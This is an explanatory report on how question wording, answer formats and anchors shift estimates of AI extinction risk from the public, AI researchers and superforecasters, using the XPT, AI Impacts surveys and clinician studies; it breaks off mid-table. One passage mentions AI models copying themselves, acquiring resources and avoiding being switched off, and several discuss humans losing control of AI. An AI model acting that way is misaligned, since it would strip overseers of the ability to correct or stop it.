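# Do the survey effects that distort public estimates of AI extinction risk also distort those of AI researchers and superforecasters?

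## The three groups, their estimates and what counts as a distortion

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't calculate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Instead, they ask members of the public, experts, and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments. A person's answer depends partly on their beliefs, but also on the wording of the question, the answer format and any other numbers on the page. Changing how the question is asked can shift the public's answers greatly. It is much less clear how far it shifts the answers of experts and superforecasters, whose estimates are the ones people usually cite as evidence about the risk.

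### Who gave the estimates

Most of the directly comparable figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Alongside the tournament, FRI asked a sample of the public some of the same questions.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the recruitment to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The superforecasters came from earlier work by his collaborator Philip Tetlock. Over a year or two, they had given very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. To find experts, the team contacted people in university labs, companies and think tanks and asked its professional contacts to spread the word. About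 500 people applied, and research assistants reviewed the applications to decide who was an expert in what. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample of experts who were willing to give four months to a forecasting project, and he does not claim that they represent experts in general. The several hundred public respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, so "the public" here is better educated than the public at large.

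The experts in the XPT included specialists in nuclear war, biology, climate and general existential risk as well as AI. On a question about AI, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists. There were few of them. Hadshar, in another write-up with FRI, puts their number at 29 for the question on AI-caused extinction.

A much larger sample of experts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. It collected its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six such venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies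 publish less and less at these venues. In this report, "AI researchers" means the AI Impacts respondents, not the domain experts of the XPT. The two samples also differ in recruitment and in what the respondents had to do.

In the XPT, participants first gave their forecasts in private. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, after which FRI merged the teams and finally showed each merged team the others' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to write down their reasons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the forecasts, puts the typical effort at dozens of hours.

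FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, and it paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. A payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so the long-run questions used a method called "reciprocal scoring". Participants first stated their own belief for no reward, then earned money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The headline extinction figures are mainly the beliefs participants stated for no reward.

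### The medians and the two gaps

Hadshar's write-up gives the AI figures for the two tournament groups, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their figures for extinction from any cause. Karger gave the public's figures in his interview.

| Group | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2% | 5% |
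| Domain experts | 3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |

The table shows two lay–expert gaps, in opposite directions. The public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI is one percentage point below the domain experts' and more than five times the superforecasters'. The medians for extinction from any cause follow the same pattern. So if the survey method inflated only the public's answers, correcting for it would move the public's median closer to the superforecasters' and further from the domain experts'.

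Neither of the other groups can serve as the yardstick either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

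The gap between the groups' estimates also varies by subject. On extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, domain experts and superforecasters both gave estimates near 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that experts do not simply overstate every small probability. That seems right, but forecasters can calculate asteroid risk from a record of past impacts, so they have less reason to rely on how the question is asked. They have no such record for AI extinction. On some AI questions, the public's estimates also differ widely from those of both other groups. In 2026 FRI asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives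 medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

All the figures in the table are medians, meaning the middle answer when answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A few high answers can raise the mean, or average, much more than the median. Suppose five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is just over 11%. If the last person had answered 10%, the mean would be about 3% and the median would still be 1%. The AI Impacts data are skewed in the same way. For the latest round's general question about extinction or a comparable loss of human power, Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. An effect that influences only a minority of respondents can therefore change the mean considerably without changing the median.

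With numbers this small, it also matters whether we compare estimates by subtracting or dividing. At the start of the XPT, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters; at the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8, so the groups began and ended roughly an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) apart. Percentage points suit questions about how much total risk people see, but orders of magnitude are better for measuring the effect of a survey method, because a change of method can lower an estimate a thousandfold and still move it by less than one percentage point.

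### How to recognise an elicitation artifact

An elicitation artifact is a difference in stated probabilities caused by how the question is asked, not by what respondents believe about the event. Because researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, they test for artifacts by randomly dividing a group in two, asking each half a different question about the same event and comparing the answers. Random division means that the halves hold the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the questions.

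The test needs many respondents. Splitting 29 AI experts in half leaves groups of 14 or 15, and medians from groups that small vary so much by chance that only a very large effect would be detectable. A survey with well over a thousand respondents can detect far smaller effects, and AI Impacts uses several versions of its extinction question.

An artifact is not necessarily an error, because the test doesn't show which answer is nearer the truth. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then mentioned that the chance of dying by lightning is around one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the right figure is about one in 50,000. Hearing one number had raised her estimate more than tenfold and, in this case, brought it closer to the figure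 he gave. Karger added that nobody yet knew whether such help improves forecasts on average.

Several things in a table of results can be mistaken for artifacts, most commonly a difference in what two questions mean. In the XPT, extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, with a deadline of 2030, 2050 or 2100. The AI Impacts questions, whose wording appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also count "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and only one of the three versions sets a time limit. Including disempowerment can raise the probability and setting a deadline can lower it, so a consistent person should often give different numbers. Changing the deadline alone can make a very large difference. XPT superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold rise that reflects seventy more years of risk.

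Professionals can miss differences in meaning. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI corrected its report on one LEAP result. The report had presented 23% as experts' probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually forecast the share of panel members who would *say* that this scenario best matched the state of AI.

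People also change their minds, which may explain why the XPT experts' median fell from 6% to 3% over months of reading counterarguments. Karger mentions persuasion and the news of that summer and autumn as possible causes. But many experts left before the end, and a median can shift when high or low forecasters leave, even if nobody revises a forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have revised much anyway, which is plausible but hard to check.

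Hadshar's figures show how much the mix of respondents alone can change a median. Only some participants filled in a survey after the tournament, and she gives the original forecasts of just those people. In this smaller group, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 is 0.225%, compared with 0.38% in the full group, and the experts' is 2%, compared with 3%. Any comparison between domain experts and AI researchers therefore needs caution, because both groups selected themselves, and in different ways.

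### The effects, and why small probabilities are vulnerable

Four effects recur in research on how people state probabilities.

A framing effect occurs when people give different answers to questions about the same event because the questions are worded differently. For example, a patient may accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but hesitate when told that 10 in 100 die.

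The response format is the form an answer must take, such as a percentage, "1 in X" odds, a choice from a list or a year. A commuter who puts the chance of missing tomorrow's train at 5% may say one in 200 when asked "one day in how many?" Formats often come with an anchor, a number shown before or within a question that pulls answers towards it. For example, the crossed-out price on a coat's sale tag raises a shopper's estimate of what the coat is worth.

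An unpacking effect is a rise in the probability people give an event when the question lists its causes or the specific forms it could take. If you ask a friend how likely a holiday is to go wrong, then ask again and mention illness, lost luggage, a strike and a cancelled flight, the second estimate will probably be higher.

A fifty-fifty answer is a reply of 50% that means "I don't know" rather than an even chance. For example, someone who has no idea whether a stranger's cousin plays the cello may well say "fifty-fifty", even though very few people play the cello.

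All four can affect any probability, but they have more room to distort estimates near zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, 1% and 0.001% are almost the same point, so a person who means "very unlikely" could mark that point and intend either, even though 1% is a thousand times larger. This confusion doesn't arise near the middle of the scale, since nobody who means 50% writes 0.05%. A whole-number scale adds to the problem because its smallest answer above zero is 1%, so anyone who thinks an event is barely possible has to choose between 1% and 0%.

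Karger suspects that people who state a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He told Rodriguez about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI extinction on a *New York Times* podcast but said something like 15% when pressed for a number. One anecdote is weak evidence, but in FRI's own survey the public's median estimate of AI extinction risk fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the same people answered in odds and were shown a list of example risks. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not yet tried this on the experts or the superforecasters.

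## Percentages, odds and example risks

The drop in the public's estimate from 2% to one in 30 million comes from two surveys that FRI ran in connection with the XPT. In the first, 912 college graduates gave their probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, people first read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

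| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment's median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. People who retell the experiment sometimes quote one number and sometimes the other, as if they were conflicting reports of the same result.

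Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude, but their ratio hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when respondents answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. So respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with extinction risk in general, but almost no idea how likely either is.

Respondents gave percentages first and odds second, so this was not the clean random comparison described earlier, and people could in principle have changed their minds in between. But ordinary changes of mind do not lower estimates by a factor of 750,000, and people who remember their first answer usually try to stay consistent with it, which would have made the drop smaller. The public's estimates clearly contain a huge elicitation artifact.

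Even if the public's percentage answers are too high, their odds answers may well be too low. In the XPT, domain experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone near 1 in 25,000. The public's odds answer for extinction from any cause, which includes natural causes, is 600 times lower. It also implies that humanity is less likely to end this century than a given baby is to become president.

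Medians are the right figures to compare here because averages depend on whether the answers are written as percentages or odds. Suppose three people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The median is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, in either format. The average of the three percentages is about 3.4%, because the most worried person's answer dominates. But the average value of X in "1 in X" is about 334,000, which corresponds to 0.0003%, because the least worried person's answer dominates. Averaging answers in the format people gave them would therefore show a large "format effect" even if the format had not changed anyone's beliefs.

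### Two changes at once

In FRI's follow-up, people answered in odds instead of percentages and also read a list of example risks, some of them extremely rare. Either change might have produced the drop.

| | No examples | Rare examples shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not tried |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tried | 1 in 15 million |

In online discussion of the report, readers disagreed about which change had shifted the estimates. One thought the examples were the more likely cause and offered a small bet on it. The example odds, which include 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million, act as anchors, and the medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are suspiciously close to 1 in 10 million.

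Another reader expected the drop to persist even with hardly any examples. He argued that people usually see odds used for very unlikely things, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for things that could easily go either way, such as an election, so a percent sign makes them think of numbers between about 5 and 95. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, and feel that both answers express the same opinion. He added that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, although they are the same.

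If the examples caused the drop, experts may have lacked a useful reference point or been spared a misleading one, because the existing expert surveys asked for percentages without such a list. If the format caused it, asking for percentages may be raising every published estimate of AI extinction risk.

The first reader proposed a way to separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. Another group would see odds, but only for fairly common things, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and an American dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be the likely cause; if only the second did, the format would be. If both groups gave intermediate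 answers, each change would have caused part of the drop.

This is a good design, but it needs two more groups. Examples of common risks are anchors too, and a list that stops at 1 in 100 might keep estimates high. A group that answers in odds without examples would isolate the effect of the format. A new group that answers in percentages without examples would provide a baseline, so the comparison wouldn't depend on an older survey.

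An anchor can inform as well as mislead, as the bee-sting exchange between Karger and his interviewer showed. A person who has never thought about the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 learns something from the lightning figure. But the list doesn't show where extinction belongs on it, and respondents may take little from it except the impression that serious answers are very small probabilities.

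### The missing test on experts

No published study appears to have asked AI researchers or superforecasters to answer in the odds format and compared their answers with percentages. The direct evidence on this format effect, the most dramatic artifact in the field, therefore covers only the public.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the team had thought about many framing effects while designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and were surprised by how much the public's estimates dropped. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's extinction figures were very big, but warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the figures could be too high or too low.

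In September 2023, about a year after the tournament ended, FRI announced a programme of research on this problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described it as a kind of "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist's principle that measuring a thing disturbs it. Until somebody asks them about a very unlikely event, most people treat it as if it could not happen. Once asked, they dwell on it and overrate it. Every survey has to ask, so switching from percentages to odds may change the size of this effect without removing it.

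The programme had two tests for skilled forecasters with good incentives. The first was whether their judgements of very improbable events contradict each other. The second was how accurate they are in simulated worlds, where the researchers control the true probability and can check the answers against it. The second test is more valuable because it would provide a correct answer, which the extinction surveys lack, and a forecaster could be perfectly consistent and still be a thousand times too high on every question. FRI was also testing new ways to ask for estimates. In Morris's example, forecasters see a comparison risk, such as death by lightning, and say whether their own estimate is higher or lower.

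Morris notes that such tests also matter for policy. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat every forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. A reader named Stan Pinsent replied that people who mean 0.000001% often write 0.001%, because 0.001% already feels like the bottom of the scale, while hardly anyone who means 0.001% writes 0.000001%. If he is right, percentages inflate estimates of remote risks on the whole. He offered this as a hunch, and the follow-up survey of the public fits it only if answers given as odds are closer to what people believe than answers given as percentages, which nobody has established.

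Pinsent suggested asking forecasters for "1 in X" as well. He also suggested having them first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would avoid using example risks such as lightning, though the list of ranges would still need a top and a bottom.

No results on odds and extinction seem to have come out of the programme so far, but researchers connected with FRI have compared other formats. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of forecasting a quantity such as a price. Forecasters can give a probability to each of several price ranges, or they can name the price that has, for instance, a 10% chance of proving too low. Participants answered the same questions in both formats at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers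 in the two formats. That design would suit the odds question well, but the formats themselves don't transfer, because extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't, and there is no quantity to divide into ranges.

LEAP may provide further evidence. One of the researchers behind the panel has said that it includes tests of framing and of the conditions under which people answer, and has promised to publish them. He regards framing as mainly a matter of how a question is phrased, and the odds result as a separate problem of measuring very small probabilities. If he is right, stable answers from LEAP's experts to questions about next year's AI systems, where 30% or 60% are reasonable replies, would not show whether their answers are stable near zero.

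An experiment on experts wouldn't have to be large. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers even a hundredfold, the effect would probably show up in a comparison of two halves of the XPT's small group of AI specialists. AI Impacts could look for much smaller effects by asking half of its respondents to answer in the form "1 in X".

### Would experts move less?

No test has been run, but the FRI employee who described the team's surprise thought that odds would have affected tournament participants less than the public. The employee argued that most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, so the question would influence their answers less. The employee also thought that superforecasters were more fluent in probability than even educated members of the public, and so less likely to make mistakes when converting between percentages and odds.

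The point about settled views applies strongly to an expert who has argued for years that the risk is 10%. That expert will answer "1 in 10" when asked for odds, because the number itself is part of the opinion. The XPT recruited many people who may fit this description. Of its experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists commonly tell each other their personal probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

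The settled-views argument applies to people who have settled on a number, and settled opinions are often vaguer than that. A machine-learning researcher may have believed for a decade that extinction is "a remote possibility we should take seriously" without ever putting a number on it. When AI Impacts asks for one, the researcher has to make it up on the spot, as the public does. The argument therefore applies best to specialists in existential risk, less well to the much larger sample of AI researchers, and only weakly to superforecasters who were new to the subject.

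People who hold to their estimates against opposing arguments may still give different numbers when the answer format changes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later FRI project that brought together 22 people whose disagreement was partly by design. One group put AI risk by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely moved towards each other, which shows that their beliefs were firm. But everyone worked in percentages throughout, so the project didn't test whether another format would have changed their numbers.

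The argument that superforecasters avoid these distortions rests on their fluency with probabilities, and the tournament offers some support for it. They put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million while answering in percentages, so the format evidently did not confine them to answers between 1% and 99%. The sceptics in Karger's later project also distinguished between small probabilities. They said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

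This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns only the relative size of a forecaster's answers. A forecaster can correctly judge that the risk by 2030 is thousands of times smaller than the risk by 2100 and still give answers that are all a hundred times too high, which only a comparison of formats would reveal.

The person who made the main reply to the FRI employee accepted that experts' estimates would move less than the public's, and superforecasters' less still, but pointed out that both could still move a lot. The public's estimates moved by six orders of magnitude. If using odds lowered experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and superforecasters' by three, everything the employee said would be true. Yet the experts' median for AI extinction would fall from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Both would be close to the lifetime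 chance of dying by lightning. The same person also asked readers to imagine that surveys had always used odds, and that the familiar statistic about AI experts was "1 in 50,000" instead of 2%. It's hard to believe that number would have influenced public debate as much.

These numbers are invented, and they don't show that a fall of that size is likely. I would be surprised if someone who had publicly defended an estimate of 3% wrote "1 in 330,000" a week later.

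 But "less" is only reassuring if somebody can put a size on it, and so far nobody has.

AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. If high estimates came mainly from people who had never considered the question and picked a small round percentage, those who had thought more should have given lower ones. This is weak evidence against treating the researchers' estimates as purely a product of the percentage format, because people who already consider AI dangerous read more about the danger. Both groups also answered in percentages, so the comparison cannot show what either would have written in odds.

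### A list with fourteen low answers

The nearest thing to direct evidence from specialists is a dispute about a survey at a conference on catastrophic risk. The organisers asked attendees to choose the option closest to their probability that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe. The 33 options were 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, and every multiple of five from 15% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%.

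Someone who had run another survey on AI risk, which simply asked people to state a probability, objected to the answer options. He argued that the organisers had signalled that low answers were normal by offering so many shades of "unlikely" and so few of "nearly certain". The low answers also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65% or 80%. He did not think the order had mattered much, and was more worried about the uneven spacing.

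He feared that a list with many small options pushes estimates down, while critics of the XPT figures fear that a percentage question pushes them up. Both could be right. The organisers had a good reason to include the small options, since someone who believes the risk is one in a million can't give that answer on a list that starts at 1%. Even their list didn't go low enough to include the public's median answer in odds, 1 in 30 million, because its smallest option, 0.0001%, is thirty times higher.

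The list may plausibly have distorted the specialists' answers, but the dispute doesn't establish whether it did or by how much. The two surveys asked different people differently worded questions, so their results could differ for several reasons. To isolate the list's effect, the organisers would have had to give the list to a random half of the attendees and a blank space to the other half.

### Clinicians and the probability of violence

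Researchers have run that kind of random comparison on experts in another field. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) asked people to read short descriptions of imaginary psychiatric patients and judge the probability that each would harm someone within three years. One patient was a 25-year-old bus driver who had no delusions, had never assaulted anyone and rarely became very angry. Others had worse histories.

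Half the participants circled a probability on a scale that ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other half used a scale with more small numbers: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, then steps of five up to 40%, and finally "greater than 40%". The first participants were 191 young adults, mostly university students. Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment with 137 clinicians at a symposium on forensic mental health, most of them psychologists, with an average of 12 years in practice. The clinicians judged eight of the 32 patients the first group had judged.

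| Judged probability of violence | Scale in steps of ten | Scale with small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Students, average of all their patients | 44% | 12% |
| Clinicians, average of all their patients | 41% | 19% |
| Students, fourth patient | 51% | 13% |
| Clinicians, fourth patient | 52% | 27% |

Experience clearly did not make the clinicians immune to the effect, though Slovic and Monahan slightly overstate its size when they call it almost as large among the clinicians as among the students. The students' average fell to about a quarter of its former level and the clinicians' to slightly under half. The fourth patient gives a fairer comparison because both groups judged the same description. There, the students' answers fell by a factor of nearly four and the clinicians' by a factor of about two. The averages for the second scale are approximate because the researchers had to choose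 a value for "greater than 40%" and used 70%.

Slovic and Monahan think people used the scales as if they were ratings, circling a position some way along the line and paying little attention to the number printed there. The students' answers fit this explanation very well. Their median answer was the fifth option on both scales, which was 40% on the scale in steps of ten and 5% on the other. The clinicians adjusted for the second scale, but not nearly enough. Their median was also 40% on the first scale, and on the second it moved up to the seventh option, 15%. To stay at 40%, it would have had to move to the twelfth.

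The clinicians ranked the patients almost identically on the two scales, with a correlation of 0.99. Whichever scale they had used, they called about a third of the cases dangerous and favoured forced treatment in about 35%. The students were slightly less inclined to do either after using the scale with small numbers. This resembles the public's answers on extinction, where the relation between the estimates for AI and for all causes stayed about the same while the estimates themselves fell sharply. An expert's belief that AI is a more serious threat than asteroids may therefore be much more reliable than the percentage they give for AI risk.

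Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, used summaries of real cases, which addresses the possible objection that judgements about imaginary patients are artificial. They wrote to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. Again, clinicians who were given more small probabilities to choose from judged patients less likely to be violent. The effect remained when the researchers gave instruction in how to make such judgements, and also when they asked for frequencies, meaning how many patients out of a number of similar ones would harm someone.

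The frequency result bears on FRI's confound. Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities. But they considered a patient with the same likelihood of violence a higher risk when that likelihood was expressed as a frequency. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "10 out of 100 patients" makes people imagine ten violent men, whereas "10%" does not. A "1 in X" answer is close to a frequency. If it makes a given risk feel worse, people who want to convey that a risk is small will give a lower estimate. So the format may lower professionals' estimates even without a list of rare examples, much as the reader who mentioned lotteries expected.

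The clinicians' results don't show how far AI researchers' estimates would move. The clinicians were judging fairly common events, and the lowest option on their scale was "less than 1 in 1,000", so their estimates could not have fallen by six orders of magnitude. On the patient both groups judged, the clinicians' estimates moved about half as many orders of magnitude as the students'. If the same proportion applied to AI experts, their estimate would fall by three orders of magnitude, half the public's six, from 3% to 0.003%. That would give the sceptics' reply some weight, but the proportion may not hold so close to zero.

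The comparison with forensic clinicians probably fits AI researchers better than superforecasters. Clinicians and AI researchers know a great deal about their subjects, but neither profession selects people for skill at stating probabilities. Tetlock's tournaments did select superforecasters for that skill, although the questions rarely called for probabilities as low as one in a million.

Slovic and Monahan suggested marking the scale with familiar events whose probabilities are well known and asking the expert to place the new case among them. FRI later took up this idea in another form with its list for the public, which included a coin flip, a lightning strike and a newborn becoming president. Morris proposes a similar comparison with lightning for forecasters. However, the choice of events may affect the answers. The same expert may give very different answers with a list that stops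 at car accidents than with one that goes on to future presidents, even though both lists are accurate.

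## How the wording of the extinction question changes AI researchers' answers

Since 2022, AI Impacts has randomly split the AI researchers it surveys into groups and asked each group a differently worded question about extinction. This experiment provides the most direct evidence so far on whether the way of asking changes experts' estimates. Nobody has given AI researchers two different answer scales, as Slovic and Monahan did with clinicians.

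### Four questions about the worst outcome

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked every respondent about the overall value of advanced AI. It told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

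AI Impacts also randomly assigned each person one of three direct questions. About half got a general version, which asked how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A quarter got a version that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The remaining quarter got the general version with a time limit of 100 years.

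| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Value: "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

AI Impacts wanted to learn both which scenarios researchers expect and how much the wording matters, so not every difference in answers between the versions is a survey artifact.

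*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the answers as mostly consistent. It also notes that the "extremely bad" answers are close to the others, which might mean that people who imagined a terrible outcome mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. The medians fit this explanation, but the mean on the value question is 9%, little more than half the mean on the general question.

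The value question drew lower answers than the direct questions, though its wording should have raised them. It asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, a wider category than extinction, and it assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which the direct questions left open. A researcher could consistently give such answers if they feared that some weaker AI will help people destroy humanity, or if they didn't regard the loss of human power as extremely bad. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested that some people may even think severe disempowerment is good. It seems unlikely that enough researchers hold such views to explain the whole gap. The five answer categories may also have contributed, as a later section discusses. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, and each respondent answered both kinds of question, so anyone could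 count how many people gave extinction a higher probability than they gave all extremely bad outcomes together.

The value question is also the oldest of the four. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so some answers can be compared over time.

| Survey | Value question, "extremely bad" | General question | Control question |
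|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Median 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5% | Median 10% |
| 2023 | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| December 2024 | – | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | – |

The dashes mark results missing from the press accounts of the latest round. Portfolio reports results for the general question separately and combines those for the three direct versions. Across all 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, and 26% said 25% or more.

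The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell by about a third, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used the same answer categories to survey authors from two of the conferences that AI Impacts uses, but found a median of 2%.

### A part that looks likelier than the whole

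The control question produced the survey's strangest result. If humans lose control of advanced AI and die out because of it, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so every future that counts for the control question also counts for the general one. The general question covers other futures too, such as one where terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone.

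In both 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for extinction through AI advances of any kind. These medians are inconsistent because the second category includes the first, so its probability can't be lower.

No single researcher made this mistake, because nobody saw both questions. But AI Impacts assigned researchers to the groups at random, so either chance or the wording produced the difference.

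The wording could have changed researchers' answers in at least two ways. The control question names a specific route to disaster, so it may have produced an unpacking effect (discussed in its own section below).

The other explanation is that researchers misread the control question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will fail to control advanced AI, and a 25% chance that such a failure would end in extinction. The researcher's answer should be 40% of 25%, or 10%. But a researcher in a hurry might read the question as "if we can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" and answer 25%. AI Impacts tested its new questions for 2023 in interviews with AI researchers and students, which can catch misreadings, but the control question dates from 2022. A misreading would still be an elicitation artifact, but clearer wording could easily fix it.

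The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the two means probably understates the effect of the wording. The control question leaves out disasters that people cause on purpose, so consistent answers would normally have a *lower* mean for it than for the general question. Suppose researchers believe the general figure of 16.2% and attribute a quarter of that risk to deliberate misuse. Their consistent answer to the control question would be about 12%, and the wording would have added about seven points instead of three. The quarter is invented, but researchers do worry about misuse. In the same survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

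The control question may have made people exaggerate a vivid danger, or it may equally have reminded them of a danger that people who got the general question overlooked. In the second case, the general figure is too low. Asking the same people both questions would show how many notice that their answers conflict, and whether they then lower one number or raise the other.

### How much the wording matters

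The medians, 5% on the general question and 10% on the control question, exaggerate the difference in answers. People like round numbers, and few will answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. On the general question 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and on the control question 51% did, a difference of only four percentage points.

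The means and shares give a better idea of the effect, but part of any difference between two groups is due to chance. The standard error measures how large that part typically is. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.

The standard errors for the shares can be calculated from the percentages and group sizes, but those for the means depend on how widely the answers spread. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the chart from the December 2024 survey as showing that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and the top quarter answered between 25% and 100%. Answers with that spread have a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, and the table's standard errors for the 2023 means are calculated on the assumption that the spread was the same.

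| Comparison (2023) | Difference in share answering 10% or more | Standard error | Difference in mean | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
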